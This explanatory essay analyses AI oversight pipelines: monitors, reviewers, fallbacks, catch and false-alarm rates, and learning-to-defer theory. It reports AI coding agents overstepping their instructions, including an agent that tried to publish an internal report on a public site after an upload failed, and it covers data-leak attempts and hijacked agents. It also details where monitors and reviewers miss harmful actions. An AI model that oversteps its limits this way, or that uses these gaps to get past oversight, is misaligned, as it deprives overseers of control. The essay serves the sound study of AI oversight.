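# When a better monitor makes an AI oversight pipeline less safe

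## How an oversight pipeline works, from monitor to final decision

An AI oversight pipeline is a series of checks between what an AI system proposes to do and what happens. Companies build these pipelines because AI systems now produce far more output than people can read. An automated first stage checks every case and flags those that seem dangerous, and something else, often a person, reviews the flagged cases more closely. Developers tend to judge the first stage by the share of dangerous cases it flags. Raising that share often improves safety, but the outcome also depends on what happens to the cases it flags.

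An incident inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, involved most parts of an oversight pipeline. A coding agent (a program that writes code and runs commands for a user) tried to upload a report to an internal drive. The upload failed, and the agent's next proposed command would have published the report on a public code-sharing site. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a separate classifier checked that command before it ran and blocked it, and the software then asked the user what to do.

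The classifier is the *monitor*, the first stage of the pipeline, which assesses each case and flags those that look harmful. Some monitors give only a yes or a no, while others give a score. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) describes a monitor for coding agents that gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a chosen threshold run at once, and the rest wait for a person. A developer can therefore flag more harmful actions by lowering the threshold, but this also flags more harmless ones. The developer can also use a monitor that tells harmful actions from harmless ones more accurately, which can flag more harmful actions without flagging more harmless ones.

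A "case" can be one command, one conversation or a whole working session, and the choice greatly affects the flag rate. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), a detector of data leaks flagged only 5.5% of the agent's calls in episodes where the agent refused to leak anything. But 59% of episodes contained at least one flag, because each episode holds many calls. Reviewing only the flagged calls would be a modest workload, whereas halting the agent at every flag would be a serious nuisance because it would interrupt most episodes.

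### Where flagged and unflagged cases go

A case that the monitor does not flag takes the *default route*, which includes any remaining safeguards. These can be substantial. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, edits files inside the user's project without a classifier check, but version control records the edits so the user can inspect them later. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, does most of its work in a sandbox, where it has no network access and can change files only in a designated folder.

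A flagged case takes the *flagged route*, which usually has one of three forms. The most familiar is human review, in which a *reviewer* upholds or dismisses the flag. In the incident above, the user was the reviewer. At other times the reviewer is a member of a safety team who reads records after the fact, and then few flags may reach a person. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) compiles Anthropic's published figures on its internal agents: the monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them, after automated filtering and summarising.

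The reviewer can also be another model. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex's Auto-review mode keeps the same agent, sandbox and limits, and changes only who reviews requests to go beyond the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The other 720 needed to leave it, so the sandbox boundary acted as a crude monitor and sent them to the reviewing model, which approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Cursor, another maker of coding tools, uses a similar design. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that its classifier blocks around 4% of the actions it checks, and that a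 block goes first to the agent, with an explanation, rather than to a person.

In the third form, the pipeline hands the flagged case to a *fallback*, a system that handles it in place of the usual one, and nobody judges the flag. For example, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how Claude Fable 5 passes flagged biology requests to a less capable model.

When a flagged action goes to a human, how carefully it is reviewed depends heavily on that person. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session and, partway through, replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the company's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own at stake, so real users may do better. Anthropic concedes that handing approval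 to the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every request carefully.

Even a poor reviewer is an improvement if the default route has no safeguards. But if colleagues read every ordinary code change before release and skip those a user has already approved at a prompt, a flag replaces a careful check with a user's hurried approval. A reviewing model can also be weaker than the default route if its approval switches off a later safeguard. Whether a fallback model is safer depends on the kind of harm. One that knows less about pathogens is safer if the user wants to make a weapon, but it may be more dangerous for a patient whose symptoms it misreads.

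### Catch rate, false-alarm rate and prevalence

A monitor's *catch rate* (also called sensitivity, recall or the true positive rate) is the share of harmful cases it flags. Its *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless cases it flags. *Prevalence* is the share of all cases that are harmful, and it depends on the traffic, not the monitor.

Take 10,000 cases, of which 100 are harmful, so that prevalence is 1%. A monitor might sort them like this:

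| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

The first row gives a catch rate of 80 out of 100, or 80%, and the second gives a false-alarm rate of 495 out of 9,900, or 5%. Only 80 of the 575 flags in the "Flagged" column, about 14%, point to real harm, even though both rates look respectable. The reviewer sees about six false alarms for every true one because the harmless group is so much larger that 5% of it is more than 80% of the harmful group.

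The share of this monitor's flags that are correct depends on how common harmful cases are. If 10% of cases were harmful, 64% of its flags would be correct, but if only one case in a thousand were harmful, fewer than 2% would be. Overlooking this effect is called the base-rate fallacy, a term from psychology. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can predict misconduct before it happens, applies the term to AI monitors. At an assumed prevalence of 8%, no model in that test both caught at least three quarters of the misconduct and was right in at least 70% of its alarms.

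When attacks are rare, most alerts can also be false for detectors of hijacked agents, which are agents that an attacker has diverted from the user's task. One detector in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning it ranked a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen harmless run about 88% of the time. With attacks at 2% of traffic and a threshold meant to catch 80% of them, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. The mix of harmless runs mattered as much as the rarity of attacks. About 12% of alerts were correct when all the harmless runs were ordinary, and about 4% when all of them were hard to tell from attacks. A false-alarm rate measured on easy harmless runs can therefore make a monitor look much better than it would on harder ones.

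The table also depends on knowing which cases are harmful. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk and label 125 coding actions. Their agreement was 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The actions were deliberately hard and the reviewers were simulated, but any count of "harmful" cases in this area depends on labels that reasonable people might dispute.

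### Adding a check versus requiring confirmation

A developer who combines two stages can *add a check*, so that either stage can stop a case, or *require confirmation*, so that a case stops only if both stages agree. In medical testing, the first arrangement is called the OR rule, or "believe the positive", and the second is called the AND rule, or "believe the negative" (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024, *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*).

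Give the monitor in the table a second stage that stops 90% of the harmful cases it examines and 20% of the harmless ones. The results are far apart:

| Arrangement | Harmful cases stopped, of 100 | Harmless cases stopped, of 9,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 80 | 495 |
| Either stage can stop a case | 98 | 2,376 |
| Both stages must agree | 72 | 99 |

Suppose the two stages have catch rates c₁ = 0.8 and c₂ = 0.9. If either stage can stop a case, harm gets past only when both miss it, so the combined catch rate is 1 − (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂) = 1 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.98. If both must agree, the combined rate is c₁ × c₂ = 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. An added check raises both the catch rate and the number of false alarms, and confirmation lowers both.

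Both formulas assume that the two stages err independently, but two models with similar training may well not. Shared blind spots do little damage under confirmation, because the second stage then mostly misses cases the first has already missed. They do hurt an added check, which helps only by catching cases the other stage missed. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* gives c₁ + c₂ − 1 as the minimum combined catch rate under confirmation, which is 70% in this example. The maximum is the lower of the two rates, which is 80%.

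In confirmation, the reviewer sees only the cases that the monitor flagged. The reviewer can dismiss a true flag but cannot catch the 20 harmful cases that the monitor missed, so the two together cannot catch more than the monitor alone. Anthropic has published results for a pipeline of this kind in Claude Code. A fast first filter errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second stage reconsiders only what the filter flags. On 10,000 real commands and other tool calls from employees, the second stage cut the false-alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4%. On 52 real cases where the agent had overstepped its instructions, the miss rate rose from 6.6% to 17%. That is a small sample, but the miss rate also rose on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, from 1.8% to 5.7%. Anthropic knowingly accepted more misses because the first filter alone would have blocked about one harmless action in twelve.

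### A lost gain and a worse system

*Whole-pipeline harm* is the harm that remains after every stage has acted, counted over both flagged and unflagged cases. If a developer replaces the monitor with one that has a higher catch rate, whole-pipeline harm may fall, stay the same or rise. The monitor's own score isn't enough to determine which, because it covers only the flagging step.

This example returns to the arrangement in which both stages must agree, and assumes that nothing else stops an unflagged case and that all harmful cases are equally bad. The old monitor flagged 80 of the 100 harmful cases and the reviewer upheld 90% of those flags, so the pipeline stopped 72. The new monitor flags 90. If the reviewer still upholds 90% of the true flags, the pipeline stops 81, which keeps nearly all of the monitor's improvement. If the reviewer now upholds only 80%, perhaps because there are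 more flags to get through, the pipeline stops 72 again and is no safer or less safe than before. If the reviewer upholds 70%, the pipeline stops 63, nine fewer than with the old monitor, so it is less safe.

Turan illustrates the bad outcome with two imaginary guards for the same coding agent, one that sends its reviewer five actions a day and one that sends five hundred. By the three-hundredth routine request, the second reviewer is clicking "approve" out of habit and lets a malicious action through. The example is based on an assumption about fatigue, which Turan then simulates, rather than on observations of people.

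Research outside AI oversight gives firmer evidence that it is at least possible for a better monitor to make a pipeline less safe. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) showed that improving one machine-learning model can make a larger system worse. In what they call a "self-defeating improvement", the new model does better on its own test, but a model that depends on its output does worse, even after retraining. They produced this effect in a system that detects cars and pedestrians from stereo images. In medicine, Fanshawe and colleagues cite early mathematical work on sequences of diagnostic tests, in which adding a test made the sequence as a whole worse for some combinations of accuracy, prevalence and benefit. Neither result shows how often an AI oversight pipeline behaves this way.

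Evidence of lost gains is easier to find than evidence of harm. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, reviewed research and practitioners' records on coding agents and found that improvements measured at one layer often fail to improve the final result. This is a reason to distrust the monitor's score as a measure of safety, but it is far from showing that better monitors cause harm. A study that follows only flagged cases and finds that reviewers dismiss many correct flags has the same limit. To show that the system got worse, a researcher needs to know what the old pipeline would have done with the same cases, including what would have happened to the newly flagged ones on the default route.

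Outsiders cannot yet make that comparison for the pipelines inside the largest AI companies. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, want independent evaluators to check whether monitors raise flags reliably and whether those flags reach appropriate review. Pistillo and colleagues found published stress tests of the monitors, but found no such tests of the people who review the flags. They quote Anthropic's acknowledgement that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its summarising and human-review steps.

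## When a higher catch rate increases total harm

A monitor only sorts cases between the default route and the flagged route, so the direct effect of a new monitor is to move some cases from one route to the other. Whether this makes the pipeline safer depends on how each route treats the cases that move.

### The harm formula

Let p be the prevalence, t the monitor's catch rate and f its false-alarm rate. Each route receives both harmful and harmless cases, so describing the routes takes four more numbers:

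| Expected harm per case | Default route | Flagged route |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful case | d₁ | r₁ |
| Harmless case | d₀ | r₀ |

Expected harm is the chance that a case ends badly multiplied by how bad the result would be. The examples below count every bad outcome as 1, so d₁ = 0.2 means that one in five harmful cases does damage despite the safeguards on the default route. A developer could use a finer scale. For example, Anthropic had a model grade coding sessions from 0, for a reversible action confined to the user's workspace, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company. Harmless cases need their own numbers because they can end badly too, such as when a system answers an ordinary question wrongly.

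The monitor flags a share t of the harmful cases, which then cause harm r₁ each on average. It misses the other 1 − t, which cause d₁ each. The same reasoning gives the harm from harmless cases, with f, r₀ and d₀ in place of t, r₁ and d₁. Weighting the two groups by how common they are gives the whole-pipeline harm per case:

H = p[(1 − t)d₁ + t r₁] + (1 − p)[(1 − f)d₀ + f r₀]

If the catch rate rises by Δt while the false-alarm rate and both routes stay the same, every term without t cancels, and the change in harm is:

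ΔH = p × Δt × (r₁ − d₁)

Since p and Δt are both positive, the sign of the change depends only on r₁ − d₁. A higher catch rate increases harm if the flagged route lets through more harm than the default route would have on the same cases. Prevalence affects the size of the change but not its direction.

This differs from how improvements backfire in systems where one model works on another's output. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016), a troubleshooting study that used an image-captioning system as its example, uses the term "non-monotonic error" for the fact that better output from one component doesn't guarantee better captions. Wu and colleagues describe one way this can happen, in which the first model becomes more accurate but the second is too simple to use the more accurate input. In an oversight pipeline, harm can rise even if the reviewer treats every case exactly as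 before, because more cases now go to the reviewer.

### Why a weak reviewer is not enough

A better monitor can still reduce harm when the reviewer is less accurate than the monitor, because the reviewer only has to improve on what would have happened without a flag.

Suppose there are 100 harmful cases and nothing stops a case unless the monitor flags it, so d₁ = 1. The reviewer stops only 30% of the harmful cases that arrive, so r₁ = 0.7. If the monitor catches 50 cases, the reviewer stops 15 and 85 do damage. If a better monitor catches 90, the reviewer stops 27 and 73 do damage. The better monitor prevents 12 more harms, even though the reviewer lets through most of the cases it flags. When d₁ = 1, any reviewer who stops some of the newly flagged cases makes the pipeline safer, as long as the new monitor still flags everything the old one did and the reviewer does no worse on the cases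 the old one flagged.

Anthropic's experiment with paid testers shows that a permission prompt can reduce or increase harm, depending on what would otherwise happen to the commands. The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, so r₁ was about 0.86 for a permission prompt. If 100 dangerous commands would otherwise have run unchecked, prompting the testers would cut the number that run to 86. If the company's classifier would otherwise have handled them, sending them to the same testers instead would raise the number from 11 to 86.

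### A flagged route that is weaker than the default route

The examples from here on use 10,000 cases, of which 100 are harmful. Suppose the default route stops 80% of harmful cases (d₁ = 0.2) and the flagged route stops 60% (r₁ = 0.4). A monitor with a catch rate of 50% leaves 50 harmful cases on the default route, where 10 do damage, and sends 50 to the flagged route, where 20 do, for a total of 30 harms. Raising the catch rate to 90% gives 2 harms on the default route and 36 on the flagged route, or 38 in total. Total harm rises steadily with the catch rate, from 20 with no monitor to 40 with a monitor that catches every harmful case.

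A higher catch rate can increase total harm when flagged cases skip the ordinary checks. Chohlas-Wood (2026) simulated such a process in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*. SNAP is the main food-assistance programme in the United States, and in the simulation, staff check applications for mistakes before the benefits go out. In the design that combines AI flags with manual searches, the AI flags specific discrepancies, and a reviewer who checks a real one corrects it 80% of the time. Staff then search whole parts of the unflagged cases, such as earned income, with a 50% chance of correcting all the errors in each part. They never search the rest of a flagged case.

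A correct flag can therefore leave more errors in a case than an ordinary search would. Suppose a household's file contains two errors of equal size in different parts. The AI flags one, and the other comes from an undisclosed job that leaves no trace in the documents. On Chohlas-Wood's assumptions, checking only the flagged part leaves 0.2 + 1 = 1.2 errors on average, because nobody looks for the undisclosed job. An ordinary search of both parts would leave 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. A false flag on a household whose only error is the undisclosed job would be even worse, because it would replace a 50% chance of correction with none.

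Across the whole simulation, though, better detection helped. Chohlas-Wood counted how many of 27 jurisdictions could get their payment error rate below 6%, the level at which they must start paying part of the benefit costs. The combined design succeeded in 25 when the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could detect, in 26 at 80% and in all 27 at 100%. Most flags helped because checking a flag was more likely to fix the error than an ordinary search was. The design was more sensitive to failures after the flag, because an ordinary search may still find an error that the AI misses, but nobody rechecks a flagged error that a reviewer fails to correct. When reviewers corrected only 60% of the real errors flagged, the number of jurisdictions below 6% fell to 24.

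The simulation does not show what effect a better detector would have if ordinary searches succeeded more often than flag checks. Chohlas-Wood raised the success rate of ordinary searches to 90%, above the 80% for flag checks, but varied one assumption at a time and so never combined this change with a better detector. The AI system is also hypothetical, and nobody has yet shown that it could find these errors reliably.

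A developer can avoid the problem by keeping the default safeguards in place for flagged cases. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) considers a person who catches 80% of hazards working alongside an AI system that catches 60%. If they err independently, both miss only 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% of hazards. The example above used the same two rates, but the 60% check replaced the 80% one. If flagged cases had to pass both, r₁ would be 0.08 instead of 0.4, and raising the catch rate from 50% to 90% would reduce the harms from 14 to about 9. The exact figures depend on independence, but even without it a higher catch rate would not increase harm, because an extra check that can only stop cases, and leaves the other checks as they were, cannot make the flagged route worse than the default route for harmful cases.

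### More flags than the reviewer can handle

The reviewer may also stop a smaller share of the flagged harmful cases because the new monitor flags more cases. Let d₁ = 1 again, and suppose there are 100 harmful cases. The old monitor catches 60 of them and the reviewer stops 80% of those, so 12 flagged cases get through along with the 40 that the monitor missed, for a total of 52. The new monitor catches 80, but the busier reviewer stops only half of those. Forty flagged cases now get through along with 20 missed ones, and the total rises to 60.

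The newly flagged cases are not to blame. There are 20 of them, all of which would have done damage before, and the reviewer now stops 10. The loss comes from the 60 cases that the old monitor was already flagging, of which the reviewer used to stop 48 and now stops 30. If r₁ rises to r₁′ as the load grows, the change in harm has two parts:

ΔH = p[Δt(r₁′ − d₁) + t(r₁′ − r₁)]

The term with Δt is the effect on newly flagged cases, and the term with t is the damage to the review of cases that were already being flagged. In this example, the pipeline is as safe as before if the reviewer's stop rate falls to 60%, and less safe if it falls further.

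A developer who counts only the monitor's misses would record this change as a success, since misses fall from 40 to 20. *Jev-LiteMAS* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a cheap model screens other AI agents' work and sends doubtful pieces to a stronger reviewing model. The paper names flawed work that the screen releases, p(1 − t) in the notation used here, as the main reliability risk. That leaves out flawed work that the reviewing model wrongly accepts. The omission matters little if the reviewer is excellent, but in the example above the omitted work accounts for most of the harm.

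The same paper gives a formula for the share of cases that go to review, which is pt + (1 − p)f in this notation. By this formula, a higher catch rate adds little to the load when harmful cases are rare. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the old monitor in the example raises 60 true flags and 99 false ones, or 159 in all. Catching 20 more harmful cases brings the total to 179. This 13% increase is unlikely to ruin a reviewer's judgement unless the reviewer was already close to the limit. If the developer instead gets the higher catch rate by lowering the threshold, and the false-alarm rate rises to 5%, the total rises to 575. Overload is therefore mainly a danger of lowering the threshold, and a monitor that separates harmful from harmless cases more accurately need not cause it.

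Even a reviewer who never tires can see fewer harmful cases with the new monitor if they can read only a fixed number of flags. Suppose a team reads 100 flags chosen at random. It would see about 38 harmful cases if it drew from the old monitor's 159 flags, but only about 14 if it drew from the new monitor's 575. Sorting the flags by risk score removes much of this problem, because a lower threshold then adds cases mostly to the bottom of the list. The choice of what to read matters a great deal at Anthropic, where Pistillo and colleagues report that people read only a tiny share of the flagged transcripts. Which harmful transcripts reach a person there probably depends more on the automated filtering after the monitor than on a few extra points of catch rate.

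Jarmak expects that as coding agents produce more work, reviewers may skim it, queues may stall, or teams may weaken the approval step itself. Skimming raises r₁, and the refusal rate of Anthropic's testers did fall from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A stalled queue does no direct damage if the flagged cases wait safely, but the team is then tempted to approve them without proper review. Jarmak also points out that reviewers who see only a risk score have two poor options, repeating the monitor's search or trusting the score. Such reviewers may do badly even with few flags.

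### False alarms that do damage

The formula for ΔH held the false-alarm rate fixed. Lowering the monitor's threshold raises that rate, so mistakes on harmless cases also affect total harm. In this example, flagged cases go to a fallback model, which prevents damage in 80% of the harmful cases it receives but makes a serious mistake on 5% of harmless cases, compared with 1% for the usual model. An unflagged harmful case always does damage.

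Lowering the threshold raises the catch rate from 60% to 70%, which reduces harm from the harmful cases by 8, from 52 to 44. It also raises the false-alarm rate from 1% to 5%, so 495 of the 9,900 harmless cases go to the fallback instead of 99. Each of the extra 396 has an added 4% chance of a serious mistake, so the lower threshold causes about 16 more mistakes and total harm rises by about 8.

In general, a lower threshold reduces total harm only if

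p × Δt × (d₁ − r₁) > (1 − p) × Δf × (r₀ − d₀)

where Δf is the rise in the false-alarm rate. At a prevalence of 1%, each percentage point of catch rate moves one harmful case, while each percentage point of false-alarm rate moves 99 harmless ones. So a very small penalty per false alarm can outweigh a large benefit per true one.

The result also depends on treating all harms as equally bad. If a harmful case did twice as much damage as a mistake by the fallback, the harm prevented and the harm added in this example would be almost equal. If the harmful cases were attempts to build a biological weapon, the lower threshold would easily be worth it. The argument is stronger when the two kinds of harm are similar in size, or when nearly all the monitor's additional flags are false.

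Developers can also make false alarms less disruptive. Anthropic reports that a false alarm in Claude Code makes the agent retry once, after which it usually finds another way to do the task. r₀ is therefore close to d₀. False alarms could be more disruptive in the review of food benefits, where Chohlas-Wood warns that incorrect flags might delay payments or lead to burdensome requests for documents. The simulation does not include these effects.

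### Other checks that relax or disappear

A better monitor can also make the default route less safe if people come to rely on it and check unflagged cases less carefully. Suppose there are 100 harmful cases, and the flagged route lets through 10% of those it receives (r₁ = 0.1) while the default route lets through 20% (d₁ = 0.2). A monitor that catches half of the harmful cases leaves 10 harms on the default route and 5 on the flagged route, for a total of 15. Raising the catch rate to 70% would reduce the total to 13 if d₁ stayed the same. But if d₁ rises to 0.35, the 30 unflagged cases cause 10.5 harms and the total is 17.5. An increase in d₁ to about 0.27 would be enough to cancel the benefit of the new monitor.

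Researchers on physical security have long studied this possibility. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States rushed to put more guards at its nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that extra guards could increase the risks they were meant to reduce, for three reasons. One failure may defeat several safeguards together ("common-mode error"), guards may leave the work to one another ("social shirking"), and an organisation that feels safer may take more risks ("overcompensation"). Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system with a growing number of guards, and the results supported two of these three hypotheses.

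Shirking and overcompensation both raise d₁. A simulation can show that these effects could outweigh the benefit of another guard, but not that they usually do. People often take more risks when they feel better protected, but this normally offsets only a small part of the protection. In the example above, the default route's failure rate had to grow by a third before the new monitor stopped being worthwhile.

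A team may also remove a check deliberately, and this can be the right decision if the check was weak. In Anthropic's test, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, including 800 that a tester approved, while the testers refused only 6 that the classifier allowed. Together, the two checks would have stopped 943 if either could stop a command. Removing the testers' check would therefore let through 6 more dangerous commands, assuming that people behaved the same way with a classifier beside them.

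### Newly flagged cases and the average flagged case

In the formula for ΔH, r₁ and d₁ describe only the cases that move. A developer is more likely to know how reviewers do on average across all flagged cases, which can be badly misleading. The old monitor already catches the more obvious harmful cases, so those that only a better monitor catches tend to be subtler, and a reviewer may find them harder too.

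Suppose a reviewer stops 90% of the 60 harmful cases that the old monitor flags. The default route stops 60% of harmful cases. A new monitor flags the same 60 and another 20, but these are harder, and the reviewer stops only 30% of them. The table shows how many harmful cases do damage:

| Harmful cases | Number | Damage with old monitor | Damage with new monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by both monitors | 60 | 6 | 6 |
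| Newly flagged | 20 | 8 | 14 |
| Flagged by neither | 20 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 22 | 28 |

A developer who assumed that the reviewer would still stop 90% of true flags would have predicted that the number of harmful cases getting through would fall from 22 to 16. Checking the reviewer's average again after the change might not reveal the mistake, because the reviewer now stops 60 of the 80 flagged harmful cases, or 75%, which is still higher than the default route's 60%.

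There is some evidence that cases that an automated check misses are also hard for people. Anthropic's testers refused 137 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked (about 15%), but only 6 of the 116 that it missed (about 5%). The second figure is based on very few refusals, and the testers did poorly on the task overall.

Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in face recognition. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, they asked 801 untrained volunteers whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Most of the pairs showed different people whom a commercial algorithm would wrongly match at some security setting. The volunteers wrongly accepted 8.5% of the pairs that the algorithm would match only at looser settings, and 21% of those it would also match at much stricter settings. They did not see the algorithm's verdict, so they were not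 deferring to it.

The experiment used only 39 different pairs, and the researchers deliberately chose the most similar-looking faces in each range, so the exact percentages may not carry over to ordinary use. Stricter settings also did not make the whole system worse, because they cut the algorithm's false matches about a hundredfold, while the share that people accepted rose only two and a half times. The narrower lesson for oversight pipelines is that a reviewer's success rate on the errors of one automated system can be a poor guide to their success rate on the errors of a better one. Edakoth and colleagues found that the volunteers' error rate varied nearly twofold even across four algorithms of comparable accuracy.

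AI reviewers can have uneven abilities too. In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) paired a general image classifier with a larger model trained mostly on pictures of dogs. When images were sent to the larger model whenever the general classifier was unsure, many were of other things, and the larger model did worse on some of these than the general classifier would have. Their optimal rule instead compares each model's chance of being right on the particular case.

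A better monitor can still reduce harm when the cases it newly flags are harder, because the default route may also stop few of them. In the table, the default route stops 60% of the newly flagged cases. If it stopped only 20%, sending them to a reviewer who stops 30% would be an improvement. Some newly flagged cases may also be easy for a reviewer. A monitor that gains access to new information, such as whether a code repository is public, may start to flag mistakes that anyone would recognise once they saw them. Determining whether the better monitor reduces harm requires comparing both routes on the newly flagged cases.

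A replacement monitor may also stop flagging some cases that the old one caught, but the catch rate shows only the net change. After outside testers attacked its classifier, Anthropic strengthened it and had them try again with attacks that the company had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. That was a good exchange, but a different one could increase harm. Out of 100 harmful cases, a new monitor might gain 20 subtle ones, of which the reviewer stops 30%, and lose 10 obvious ones, of which the reviewer used to stop 90%. The catch rate rises by ten percentage points, but the reviewer stops 6 more subtle cases and 9 fewer obvious ones. If nothing else stops unflagged cases, the pipeline lets through three more harms than before, even though neither the reviewer nor the default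 route has changed.

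## What the theory of deferral says about routing cases

Machine learning researchers have long studied how to decide which cases to pass on, and to whom. They usually consider a classifier that can either answer a question itself or hand it to someone else, and they call the theory of training such a system *learning to defer*. In an oversight pipeline, the default route corresponds to the classifier and the flagged route to whoever receives the case.

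### From a fixed cost to a fallible reviewer

In 1970, C. Chow studied pattern-recognition systems that could refuse to classify an item. Chow assigned one penalty to a wrong answer and another to a refusal. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* explains that the best policy is to refuse whenever the expected penalty for answering exceeds the penalty for refusing. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and c for a refusal, the system should refuse when its chance of being wrong exceeds c. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), c is 0.2 and there are two possible answers, so the system answers only when it is more than 80% sure of one of them.

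Chow's rule requires the true chance of error. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) warns against using the rule with confidence scores estimated from data, because those scores are inexact. The rule also requires a single value of c, which makes sense only if refused items go to someone who does equally well on all of them. Suppose a doctor misdiagnoses 10% of patients whatever their illness, and an extra appointment is as bad as 0.05 of a misdiagnosis. Then c is 0.15 for every patient referred to that doctor.

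Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proved that learning to refuse is the special case of learning to defer in which the next decision-maker has the same loss on every case, which is true of few reviewers. In one of their examples, a model that looks for skin cancer does badly on melanomas without pigment, so a rule based on the model's uncertainty would pass those patients to a doctor. If the doctor does even worse on them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty. Madras and colleagues concluded that developers should train and evaluate the whole pipeline, not just the model.

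*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) defines the system's loss as the classifier's mistakes on the cases it keeps plus the expert's mistakes on the cases it receives. If deferring adds no other loss, the best policy is to pass a case to the expert when the expert is at least as likely as the classifier to be right. Applying this policy requires knowing when the expert errs, but not what the expert would answer.

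In one experiment, Mozannar and Sontag had records of human annotators for only a small part of an image collection. They trained a model on that part to predict the annotators' errors, and used its predictions to fill in the rest. The resulting system was right on 96.3% of test images. A simpler system, which trained the classifier without regard to the annotators and then compared the estimated confidence of the classifier and the annotators, was right on 95.1%, no better than an average annotator working alone. But the more accurate system passed nearly half of the images to annotators, compared with about a fifth for the simpler one, so it would be less attractive if annotators' time were scarce.

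Another of their experiments shows that a combined system's behavior can be hard to predict from its parts. A classifier looked for hateful and offensive tweets, and Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often it wrongly flagged harmless tweets in African-American English than other harmless tweets. The gap was 0.226 for the classifier and 0.03 for a simulated expert. When the simpler kind of system combined them, the gap was 0.449, about twice the classifier's own. With a different simulated expert, whose gap was larger, at 0.084, the combined gap fell to 0.151.

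### The optimal rule for deferring

Jitkrittum and colleagues added a cost for using the second decider. They studied pairs of models in which a cheap model looks at every case and a more expensive one sees only some. Let η₁(x) be the first model's chance of being right on case x, η₂(x) the second model's chance, and c the cost of deferring. The optimal rule is to defer when

η₂(x) − η₁(x) > c

Whether to route a case to the second model depends on both models' chances of getting it right. With c = 0.05, if the first model has a 60% chance of being right on a case and the second has a 62% chance, the case should stay with the first, even though the first is quite unsure. If the chances are 90% and 99%, the case should go to the second, even though the first would probably get it right.

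Jitkrittum and colleagues also derived how much any other rule loses. Write α(x) = η₁(x) − η₂(x) + c for the net loss from deferring case x, which is negative when deferring is worthwhile. If R(r) is the expected error plus deferral cost under some rule r, and r* is the optimal rule, then

R(r) − R(r*) = E[(1[r(x) = 1] − 1[α(x) < 0]) × α(x)]

Here r(x) = 1 means that the rule defers case x, 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false, and E is the average over cases. When the rule makes the optimal choice, the two indicators cancel and the case adds nothing. A case adds α(x) if the rule wrongly defers it and −α(x) if the rule wrongly keeps it. Either way, a routing mistake adds the gap between the two options, so mistakes matter very little where the options are nearly equal. For example, wrongly deferring a case on which the chances are 90% and 70% adds 0.25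 if c is 0.05. If 5% of all cases are like this, they add 0.0125 to the average.

This rule treats all errors as equally serious, but Jitkrittum and colleagues note that it extends easily to errors of different severity. For an oversight pipeline, let d(x) be the expected harm from case x on the default route and r(x) its expected harm on the flagged route. The optimal policy flags x when d(x) − r(x) > c. This applies the comparison behind the harm formula to each case separately.

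### When confidence is good enough

Many pairs of models use a simpler rule, deferring whenever the first model's confidence is low. Jitkrittum and colleagues proved that this gives the best possible accuracy for any given number of deferrals if ranking cases by the first model's chance of being right puts them in the same order as ranking them by its advantage over the second model. The two rankings always agree when the second model is equally likely to be right on every case, as Chow's fixed cost assumes. They can also agree when the second model's accuracy varies.

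The simple rule often works well in practice. When the second model was a larger classifier trained on the same broad range of images, a rule that also used that model's confidence did little better. Jitkrittum and colleagues identified and tested three situations in which the simple rule does worse.

The first is a *specialist* second model, like the dog classifier in their experiment, where 119 of the 1,000 image categories were kinds of dog. The researchers trained this larger model on all the dog pictures and a varying share of the others. When they included all the others, the simple rule was competitive. When they included only 4% or 2%, it fell behind a rule that compared the two models' confidence, because it kept deferring pictures that the specialist could not classify. Using the specialist's confidence isn't a complete solution, because a version trained only on dogs could be highly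 confident about pictures of other things.

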